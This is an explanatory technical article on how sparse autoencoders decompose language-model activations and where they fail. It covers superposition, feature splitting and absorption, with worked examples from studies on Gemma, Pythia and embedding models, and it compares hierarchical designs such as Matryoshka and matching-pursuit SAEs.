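# Limits of sparse autoencoders for recovering hierarchical, compositional and context-dependent features

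## How a sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. It rewrites each internal state, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept the larger network uses, such as a city, a verb tense or a bug in computer code, so that a person could read off what the network represents at a given moment. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computations inside neural networks. Its use has grown quickly, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of it. It is fairly well established that SAEs find many readable directions, but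 much less clear whether they recover concepts that nest inside one another, combine, or shift with context.

### Activations and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. Each layer reads that vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the value of such a vector at one token and one layer; the term also covers the outputs of components inside a layer. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the word "bank" can already reflect a mention of a river two sentences earlier.

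Reading an activation one number at a time works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect single coordinates in the residual stream to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could change the axes of such a space, reverse the change in the weights that read from it, and get an identical model.

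### Features as directions, and more of them than dimensions

Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in place of meaningful coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a model represents each feature (a concept or variable that it uses) as a direction in activation space, and that these directions add up. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and strength $z_i$, then

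$$a \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$$

where $a$ is the activation. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis in much this way, as a plain sum of concept vectors. The idea goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There is also an engineering argument for it: neural networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step.

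The evidence that features are directions depends a good deal on which features researchers look for. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on Othello moves. Researchers got 62–75% accuracy when they looked for a direction separating black stones from white ones, and 99% when they looked for one separating "my stones" from "your stones". The survey also distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, and the weak form is hard to falsify. An SAE needs something close to the strong form to hold, at least for the features one hopes to find with it.

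A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but this does little harm if features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues left open how far the geometry of these toy networks carries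 over to large models.

A linear probe may not be able to recover features even if the model stores them along directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish between storing features linearly and being able to read them linearly. A linear probe for a feature is a vector whose inner product with the activation estimates the feature's strength. Researchers fit it on labelled examples, often by logistic regression, and it is the usual supervised benchmark for SAEs. Suppose that "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the overlapping direction (0.6, 0.8). The probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) still read the two features perfectly, because each probe is at right angles to the other feature's direction. The best direction for detecting a feature can therefore differ from the direction along which the model stores it.

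This trick fails when many features share few dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, linear reading needs a number of dimensions that grows roughly with $k^2$, whereas nonlinear decoding needs only about $k \log(m/k)$. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a million concepts with 100 active. With the unknown constants set to one, nonlinear decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear reading about 20,000. A typical model, with 4,096 dimensions, falls between the two. These results cover the worst case over every possible combination of $k$ features, so real text may well need fewer dimensions.

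### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to work backwards from the activation to the features. Its units are latents. Many papers use "feature" for these units too, but a unit and the concept it is meant to detect come apart whenever the method fails, so it helps to have two words. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, with $a$ for the activation, the encoder and decoder are

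$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one latent and measures how strongly the activation points its way. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero, which leaves $f$, a long list with few non-zero entries. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that a latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{a}$, and these columns together form the dictionary. The vectors $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are constant offsets. Training minimises

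$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda S(f)$$

that is, the squared reconstruction error plus a term $S$ that grows as the code gets less sparse, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between the two. The average number of latents active on an input is the L0. There are four common ways of keeping it low:

- **L1** adds the sum of the latents' strengths to the loss, which pushes weak latents to zero but also shrinks the strong ones.
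- **TopK**, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted for language models, keeps the $k$ strongest latents on each input and needs no penalty.
- **BatchTopK** keeps the $n \times k$ strongest across a batch of $n$ inputs, so that some inputs can use more latents than others; after training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains.
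- **JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

The JumpReLU penalty is a count of active features, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate a gradient from activations close to the threshold. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art.

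### A small example

In this example, an SAE with four latents, one more than there are dimensions, receives the activation $a$ = (3.0, 2.0, 0.3). Each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, and the decoder offset is zero. The labels are for illustration.

| Latent | Direction | Inner product with $a$ | ReLU, offset −0.5 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
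| question | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| French | (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| law | (−0.6, 0, −0.8) | −2.04 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU, the activation function of the early SAEs, sets negative values to zero. Here it needs the offset of −0.5 to bring the weak "French" signal to zero, but the offset also lowers the two latents that should be active. The reconstruction is (2.5, 1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.59. An L1 penalty with $\lambda$ = 0.1 adds 0.1 × (2.5 + 1.5) = 0.4, for a loss of 0.99. JumpReLU sets "French" to zero without changing the other two latents. It has the same number of active latents, two, but its reconstruction is (3.0, 2.0, 0), with a squared error of 0.09.

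In this example, more than one code reconstructs the activation exactly, and this ambiguity underlies most of the problems discussed later. The code (3.0, 2.0, 0.3, 0) is exact, but so is (3.6, 2.0, 1.1, 1.0), in which "law" is active. With more latents than dimensions, there are infinitely many such codes. They all have zero reconstruction error, so the choice among them depends on sparsity, which favors the first code. That code is correct only if the model itself uses few features at a time and the dictionary already contains the right directions.

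An SAE's encoder is amortised: it computes the code for each input in one fixed pass, whereas classical dictionary learning searches for the sparsest code on each input. Bricken and colleagues chose this weaker method because it scales to billions of activations, and because they worried that iterative methods might recover features the model itself cannot read. The drawback is that a ReLU latent is a linear probe with an offset and a cut-off, and Garg and colleagues show that such additions do not much raise the number of features one can read.

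### From one layer to a commercial model

Sparse coding began in computational neuroscience in the 1990s, and two groups brought SAEs to wide notice in language-model research in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They had a language model describe each latent and then predict its activity from the description. Latents scored higher on this test than neurons or directions from principal component analysis, though the advantage had almost disappeared by the final layer. Weeks later, Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 neurons in a one-layer model into 4,096 latents. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34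 million latents on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance. One latent fired on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. But about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired over ten million tokens, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to test whether it captured the model's computations.

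### Measuring recovery

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction. It does not mean correct features, since the "law" code above would also score 1.

Measuring recovery directly requires knowing the true features, but *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs on language models, notes that no such labels exist for a model's internal features. Researchers therefore also test SAEs on artificial activations. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) mix 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space and check what an SAE finds. They treat each latent as a detector for the ground-truth feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. Recall is the share of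 the feature's appearances on which the latent fires, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For example, if a text has 120 dog tokens and a "dog" latent fires on 80 tokens, 72 of them about dogs, its precision is 72/80 = 0.90, its recall is 72/120 = 0.60, and its F1 is 0.72.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares whole dictionaries. To compute it, one pairs latents one-to-one with ground-truth features to maximize the total match, then averages the match over the pairs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the match as the absolute cosine between the latent's decoder direction and the feature's true direction. Others correlate the activations across many inputs, and the two versions are not interchangeable. Because the MCC is an average, it can hide a poorly recovered feature. For example, matches of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 give an MCC of 0.75.

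### Three kinds of structure that strain the method

The SAE loss has implicit assumptions about the features it is meant to find. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) makes them explicit by interpreting the loss in Bayesian terms. Minimising squared error plus a penalty amounts to finding the most probable code under some prior over codes. Because the penalty is a sum with a separate term for each token, the implied prior treats every token as an independent draw. The linear hypothesis adds the assumptions that features vary independently of one another and that each has a single direction.

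Features in a hierarchy are not independent. A spaniel is a dog, so "spaniel" is never present without "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reproduce this in their artificial data by switching off a child feature whenever its parent is off. They can also make sibling features, such as "dog" and "bird", mutually exclusive. Describing a spaniel correctly takes two active latents, one general and one specific. A sparsity penalty favors replacing them with a single latent whose direction merges the two, because fewer latents are then active. This can lead to feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on specific cases.

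Compositional structure reuses parts, so the parts of a red square also appear in red circles and blue squares. A good dictionary would have separate latents for "red" and "square" that also apply to combinations absent from its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues test this by training on some combinations of concepts and holding out others. The assumption that features are independent is again doubtful here, because real data pair some concepts far more often than others, and one latent for a frequent pair gives a sparser code than two latents for its parts. The assumption that each feature is a single direction is also doubtful. Adding the directions for "red", "square", "blue" and "circle" gives the same total for a red square beside a blue circle as for a blue square beside a red circle, so a model that distinguishes the two scenes must represent something more than these four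 directions.

Structure is context-dependent when the same word, or the same latent, means different things in different texts. SAEs can capture some of this structure because attention has already added context to the activation. Cunningham and colleagues found one latent for certain apostrophes, another for those in "I'll" and "they'll", and a third for those in "don't" and "won't". The assumption that tokens are separate fits less well over longer stretches of text. Lubana and colleagues measured activations in two language models and found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance at a given token, and that the number of dimensions the activations occupy rises steadily through a text. Strong regularities in the data can override a mismatched prior, so the prior alone does not determine what an SAE learns. But a sparsity budget that suits the start of a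 document may be too small a few hundred tokens later, when the activations occupy more dimensions.

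## Why general features fail to fire on specific cases

Researchers understand the effects of hierarchy better than those of the other structures that SAEs handle poorly. They can trace feature absorption from the loss function to its effect on a single word.

### One general latent becomes several

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a general latent from the smaller dictionary often splits into several specific ones. "Mathematics" might become "algebra" and "geometry". Bricken and colleagues first described this effect, called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 7112 fires on tokens with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens with a capital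 "L", so both are needed to cover "starts with L".

Chanin and colleagues detect such splits by training probes on only the best latent for a letter, then the best two, the best three and so on. They count a split when one more latent raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. For "L", the second latent raises F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

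A split like this does little harm because each latent follows a rule that a person can state, and anyone who finds both latents can combine them. Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues named, is worse because the latent still looks general and the cases it skips can seem arbitrary.

### Why the unfaithful code is cheaper

Suppose "dog" and "spaniel" have directions $p$ and $c$, which are perpendicular unit vectors, and that both features have strength 1 when present. The activation for a spaniel is then $p + c$. A faithful code uses two latents, each with strength 1. But if the "spaniel" latent points along $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct the activation alone, with strength $\sqrt{2}$.

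| Code for a spaniel | "dog" latent | "spaniel" latent | Squared error | Active latents | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Absorbed | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both codes reconstruct the input exactly, but the absorbed code is sparser, so the sparsity penalty favors it. The absorbed code needs the "dog" latent to be off for spaniels and on for other dogs. An encoder can do this by taking the input's inner product with $p - c$. For a poodle, ignoring its own breed direction, the result is $p \cdot (p - c) = 1$. For a spaniel, it is $(p + c) \cdot (p - c) = 0$. The encoder therefore detects "dog but not spaniel", while the latent's decoder direction is still exactly $p$. Someone who checks the decoder direction, or reads the texts on which the latent fires most strongly, will see what looks like a clean "dog" latent.

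A shortage of latents causes feature hedging but not this failure, since each code needs a dictionary of two latents. Merging the features depends on the hierarchy, because if the "spaniel" feature sometimes appeared without the "dog" feature, the merged latent would add an unwanted "dog" component to those reconstructions.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with four latents. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features appear only alongside the common one, still on 5% of inputs. The common feature's latent kept the right decoder direction but did not fire when the rarer feature was present. The rarer feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two features'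 directions. The other two features were unaffected.

They also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. The proof considers a family of codes with a dial $\delta$ that runs from 0 (faithful) to 1 (fully absorbed). The parent's encoder reads along $p - \delta c$, and the child's decoder adds $c + \delta p$. When both features are present, the parent latent has strength $1 - \delta$ and the child latent has strength 1, so the reconstruction is

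$$(1 - \delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

for every value of $\delta$. The expected L1 cost of the two latents is

$$P(\text{both})\,(2 - \delta) + P(\text{parent alone})$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. With the toy model's frequencies, 5% for both and 20% for the parent alone, it goes from 0.30 to 0.25. (On a joint input the cost falls from 2 to 1 here, and not to 1.41, because the proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1. With the length fixed at 1, the cost is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which also falls all the way.) So there is a downhill path from the faithful code to the absorbed one, and gradient descent has a reason to follow it. The proof does not compare codes outside this family, and it assumes that both features always have the same fixed strength.

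Chanin and colleagues found what they call partial absorption when they let the parent feature's strength vary. The parent latent fired at 0.22 on inputs that contained both parent and child at full strength, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. It turned off completely once the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. A weaker version appeared when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

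TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but they can absorb too, because a latent saved on one feature can be used for another. In a toy model with 12 features, a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 2$ showed the same pattern. However, the stated probabilities imply an average of 2.14 active features per input, so a faithful code did not quite fit within $k$. If $k$ were large enough for the faithful code, a TopK SAE would gain nothing in reconstruction from absorption, whereas an L1 penalty favors absorption however many latents are active.

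### A latent for "starts with S" that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using the first letter of a word, a concept whose labels are certain. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, prompts with a few solved examples followed by an unsolved word, and applied SAEs to the activation at that word. In a layer-3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most words that begin with "s" but not on "short", even though a linear probe finds the "S" information in the activation and the model can spell the word.

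On "short", latent 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, fires instead of latent 6510. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on this token as latent 6510 normally does, so it adds roughly the same amount of the "S" direction.

The researchers ran two ablations to test whether the model uses this component. An ablation sets a latent to zero and measures the change in the output, here the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 had an effect above 6, and no other latent came close to 0.5. When the researchers removed only the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the latent had no significant effect. The model therefore relies on the "S" component of a latent that anyone would label "short"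 to identify the word's first letter. Someone monitoring only latent 6510 would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the letter.

### How often absorption happens

Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate for a letter as

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of tokens the probe correctly identifies}}$$

Measuring absorption starts with collecting all the latents into which a letter's feature has split, so that ordinary splitting does not count. The next step is to find the tokens that the probe gets right but on which none of those latents fires. Such a token counts as an absorption if the latent with the largest ablation effect has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent. Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 "s" tokens, the "s" latents miss 150 of them,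 and 60 of those misses meet both conditions. The absorption rate is then 6%, although recall has fallen by 15 points.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but report that the results are not very sensitive to them. For instance, any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should work as well as 1.0.

*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. Raising the L0 might therefore reduce absorption, but letter latents in high-L0 SAEs tended to have low precision and high recall, while those in low-L0 SAEs had the reverse. The average F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and about 50–100 in the second half. The best L0 varied by letter, and no SAE matched the probe.

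The metric stops at layer 17 of the model's 26. By about layer 18, attention has copied the first-letter information to the position where the model will answer, so an ablation at the original word no longer has any effect. Absorption may well continue in later layers, but this method cannot detect it there. In the layers it covers, the metric probably undercounts absorption. It misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction, and it misses partial absorption because it requires the general latents to be completely off.

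In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) question whether these cases reflect a hierarchy at all. They compared the sets of tokens on which latents fire in 36 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, the best latent for "s" represents something more like "s near the start of the token". It misses 682 tokens that begin with "s", and a latent for the fragment "st", which also fires on "estanding", fires on 306 of these instead. Across the 36 SAEs, 99.99% of absorbing latents were not nested with their parent latent in either direction. This partly follows from the definition, since an absorbing latent must fire on something its parent misses. But half of the tokens on which these latents fire do not begin with the letter in question, which suggests overlapping categories more than a parent and its children. Part of the mismatch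 may therefore come from how the researcher defines the concept. If the model does not represent "starts with S" quite as a person would define it, a latent can fail on some "s" words and still be faithful to the model.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also found that the absorption rate correlates strongly with the share of missed tokens on which another latent fires instead (0.95), but only weakly with the overall share of missed tokens (0.15). Low recall alone is therefore poor evidence of absorption. As L0 grew, the probability that the parent latent fires when the child latent does rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99, but at the highest L0 latents had become so broad that they mixed several meanings. In TopK SAEs, the parent latent's score on absorbed tokens was usually still positive but too low to rank in the top $k$. That differs from the L1 toy model, where the encoder itself excludes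 the child, and it suggests that a larger $k$ would let some of these parent latents fire.

### The same word for a different collapse

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for something else: several children collapse into one shared direction, and the dictionary loses the distinctions between them. In their model, each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$. The unit vector $v$ belongs to the parent, $r_i$ is specific to the child and at right angles to everything else, and $\alpha$ measures how distinctive the children are. If $k$ children are active at once (this $k$ is not the TopK budget), the activation is

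$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} r_i$$

where $S$ is the set of active children. One option is to give each child its own latent. The reconstruction is then exact, and the cost is $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the price of each active latent. The other option is a single parent latent with strength $k$. It costs only $\lambda$ in sparsity but loses all the child-specific parts, for an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent is cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

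$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

For example, with three active children and $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is at $\lambda = 0.375$. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the loss is 0.90 with separate children and 1.05 with the shared parent. At $\lambda = 0.4$, it is 1.20 with separate children and 1.15 with the shared parent.

The formula requires at least two active children. With only one, the parent latent saves nothing and still adds error, so the boundary does not explain why a latent misses the single word "short". Zhang, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not predict the failure that Chanin and colleagues measured. The two papers use nearly opposite labels. The separate child latents in *HiPACE* point along $v + \alpha r_i$, so each already contains the parent's direction, as an absorbing latent does.

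The evidence for the boundary is strong on artificial data and weaker elsewhere. Predicted and observed transitions agreed within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings, but that test compared the two strategies' losses directly and involved no training. When the researchers trained TopK SAEs, 12 of 16 settings came within one unit of the predicted budget. Their preregistered test on the small language model Pythia-160m failed. They had predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the estimated boundary and how often one latent dominated a family of related words, but found +0.41. They attribute this to family size affecting the measure. They then developed a different statistic, based on how well decoder directions match parents and children, and fixed it before testing new word families. It gave correlations of −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, both stronger than any from 500 random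 regroupings of the words. This is reasonable evidence that decoder directions reflect word families. It is weaker evidence for the formula, which concerns the number of children active at once, because the test used a proxy for that number.

### Do larger dictionaries bring the general features back?

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proposes that a model's activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features, and that an SAE with suitable sparsity recovers the most common ones first. If so, a larger dictionary should keep most of the features a smaller one found and add rarer ones, and general features that disappear through splitting should eventually return.

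One explanation of feature splitting is that a dictionary has a limited number of latents. Suppose there are three features, "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has one latent available for them, it learns a blend that fires on all pets. If it has two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on pets in general. If it has three, it can represent each feature separately.

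Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They raised $k$ from 32 in the smaller dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. They counted two latents as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Of the latents in the 4,096-wide dictionaries, 72.6% for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. At 32,768 latents, the shares were only 48.5% and 38.9%, even though there were just two larger dictionaries to match. This drop fits the theory, which guarantees stability only for common features. The matches are still good evidence against the view that larger dictionaries simply replace general latents with specific ones.

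A matching direction does not show that a latent fires when it should, however. In the absorbed code for a spaniel, the "dog" latent had a perfect direction and still failed. Peng and colleagues' own data contain a similar case. For each width, they picked the latent that best detects words starting with "a" and measured its recall on words with particular two-letter beginnings:

| Dictionary width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
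|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The latent at width 2,048 misses most words that start with "ab", "ap" or "as". Yet its direction is about 0.92 times the "a" direction from the largest dictionary, plus a small amount of "ah", so it would easily pass the 0.7 threshold for a match. Separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contain about a third of the "a" direction, which looks just like absorption.

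The largest dictionary does much better, in both the direction of its latents and when they fire. The general latent fires on at least 93% of the words in all four groups, while separate latents detect "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as" with recalls between 0.75 and 0.87. Peng and colleagues also tested continents and countries, and the biological classification of species. Average F1 at every level of all three hierarchies was highest at one of the two largest widths. So a dictionary can contain both general and specific latents that work, although the results of Chanin and colleagues might suggest otherwise.

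It is harder to judge how complete the recovery is. In one of their analyses, Peng and colleagues count a category as recovered if its best latent has an F1 above 0.6. A latent with perfect precision can meet that threshold with a recall of only 0.43. Latent 6510, which fails on "short", would meet it easily with its score of 0.81. High recall on two-letter groups also does not rule out gaps on single words, where Chanin and colleagues found absorption.

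Peng and colleagues also prove a version of their result for hierarchies, but the assumptions remove most of the pressure to absorb. The SAE may use exactly as many latents per input as there are active features, so it can always give each active feature its own latent. A child can also be stronger than its parent. If the parent has strength $z_p$ and the child $z_c$, absorption replaces the parent latent's strength with $z_p - \delta z_c$. A latent cannot be negative, so when the child is much stronger than the parent, the absorbed code cannot reconstruct the input exactly. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the two strengths are always equal, so this error never arises. Real features may well lie between these two cases, where the toy model showed partial absorption.

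Both groups attribute much of the problem to sparsity. The dip at intermediate widths disappeared when Peng and colleagues also gave the smaller dictionaries $k = 128$, so the low $k$ probably caused it more than the width did. They suspect that the large SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet were also too sparse, and argue that allowing more active latents reduces the need for dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy, such as Matryoshka SAEs or *Tree SAE* (2026), which requires a parent latent to fire whenever its child does. But the number of active latents has to be about right. In a toy model with an average of 11 active features, *Sparse but Wrong* reports that an SAE with an L0 of 5 got every latent at least partly wrong, while one with an L0 of 18 learned many correctly but mixed others together. Nobody knows the true number for a language model, and Chanin and colleagues found that it seems to differ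 from letter to letter. Peng and colleagues have so far tested only embeddings of whole texts, and they name residual streams, where Chanin and colleagues found absorption, as a natural next step.

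## Dictionaries designed for hierarchy, compared on data with known features

Besides adjusting sparsity, researchers have tried to redesign the SAE so that general latents keep firing on specific cases. Four such designs appeared between March 2025 and May 2026. The two most often compared have had mixed results in tests on artificial data, where the true features are known.

### Matryoshka SAEs

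A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and requires the first ones to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 had to reconstruct the input alone, and so did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. The loss adds up the errors:

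$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert a - \hat{a}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix sizes and $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. If the SAE has an L1 penalty, each prefix gets its own. The early latents contribute to every term of the sum, so it pays for them to learn general features. Later latents contribute only to the larger prefixes and can specialise.

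To see why this discourages absorption in the spaniel example, suppose the first prefix contains only the "dog" latent and the second contains both "dog" and "spaniel".

| Code for a spaniel | Squared error, "dog" only | Squared error, both latents | L1 cost, summed over prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | 0 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Absorbed | 2 | 0 | 0 + 1.41 = 1.41 |

In an ordinary SAE, the absorbed code has the lower loss for any positive $\lambda$. Here it adds 1 to the error and reduces the sparsity penalty by $1.59\lambda$, so it has the lower loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.63. The BatchTopK version has no sparsity penalty, but a "dog" latent that does not fire on spaniels still raises the error of the smaller prefixes.

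Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on a toy tree of features, where an ordinary SAE absorbed the parent features but the Matryoshka SAE did not. On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It also needed only one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, it reconstructed slightly less of the variance (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. The lost variance may have little effect on the language model's predictions. At higher L0, the model predicted text about as well from Matryoshka reconstructions as from those of competing designs.

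The ordering also does not specify which late latents are children of which early ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not guarantee the same general latents in another run or at another sparsity level.

### Matching pursuit SAEs

An ordinary encoder scores all latents at once. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, chooses them one at a time and removes what each has explained before choosing the next. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE around it. The SAE has no separate encoder and works directly with the decoder directions $d_j$, each of length 1:

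1. Set the residual $r_0$ equal to the activation $a$.
2. Find the latent $j$ whose direction has the largest inner product with the residual, $d_j \cdot r_t$.
3. Add that inner product to the latent's strength, and subtract its contribution: $r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_j \cdot r_t)\, d_j$.
4. Return to step 2 until $k$ rounds are complete.

The design is meant for features that are orthogonal across levels of a hierarchy but may overlap within a level, a geometry Costa and colleagues call conditional orthogonality. For example, let "dog" be (1, 0, 0), "spaniel" (0, 1, 0) and "poodle" (0, 0.8, 0.6). The two breeds overlap heavily, and both are orthogonal to "dog". The activation (1, 2, 0) contains "dog" with strength 1 and "spaniel" with strength 2.

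| Round | Residual | "dog" | "spaniel" | "poodle" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | "spaniel", strength 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | "dog", strength 1 |

After two rounds the residual is zero and the code is correct. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ that encoded with the same directions would pick the two highest scores from the first row, "spaniel" and "poodle", and miss "dog". Subtracting "spaniel" first removes the part of the "poodle" score that comes from its overlap with "spaniel".

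However, matching pursuit does not prevent absorption. With the absorbed dictionary from the spaniel example, the merged "spaniel" latent scores 1.41 on the activation $p + c$ and "dog" scores 1, so matching pursuit selects the merged latent, which leaves no residual. This may be why *Tree SAE* found that matching pursuit SAEs did worse than ordinary TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting in GPT-2 small.

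Costa and colleagues got a better result with matching pursuit on a toy tree of 20 concepts, in which three of the 11 parents had three children each. Ordinary SAEs absorbed the parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart, but gave siblings directions that pointed partly away from each other. Matching pursuit recovered both the parent-child and sibling structure as long as siblings did not overlap too much.

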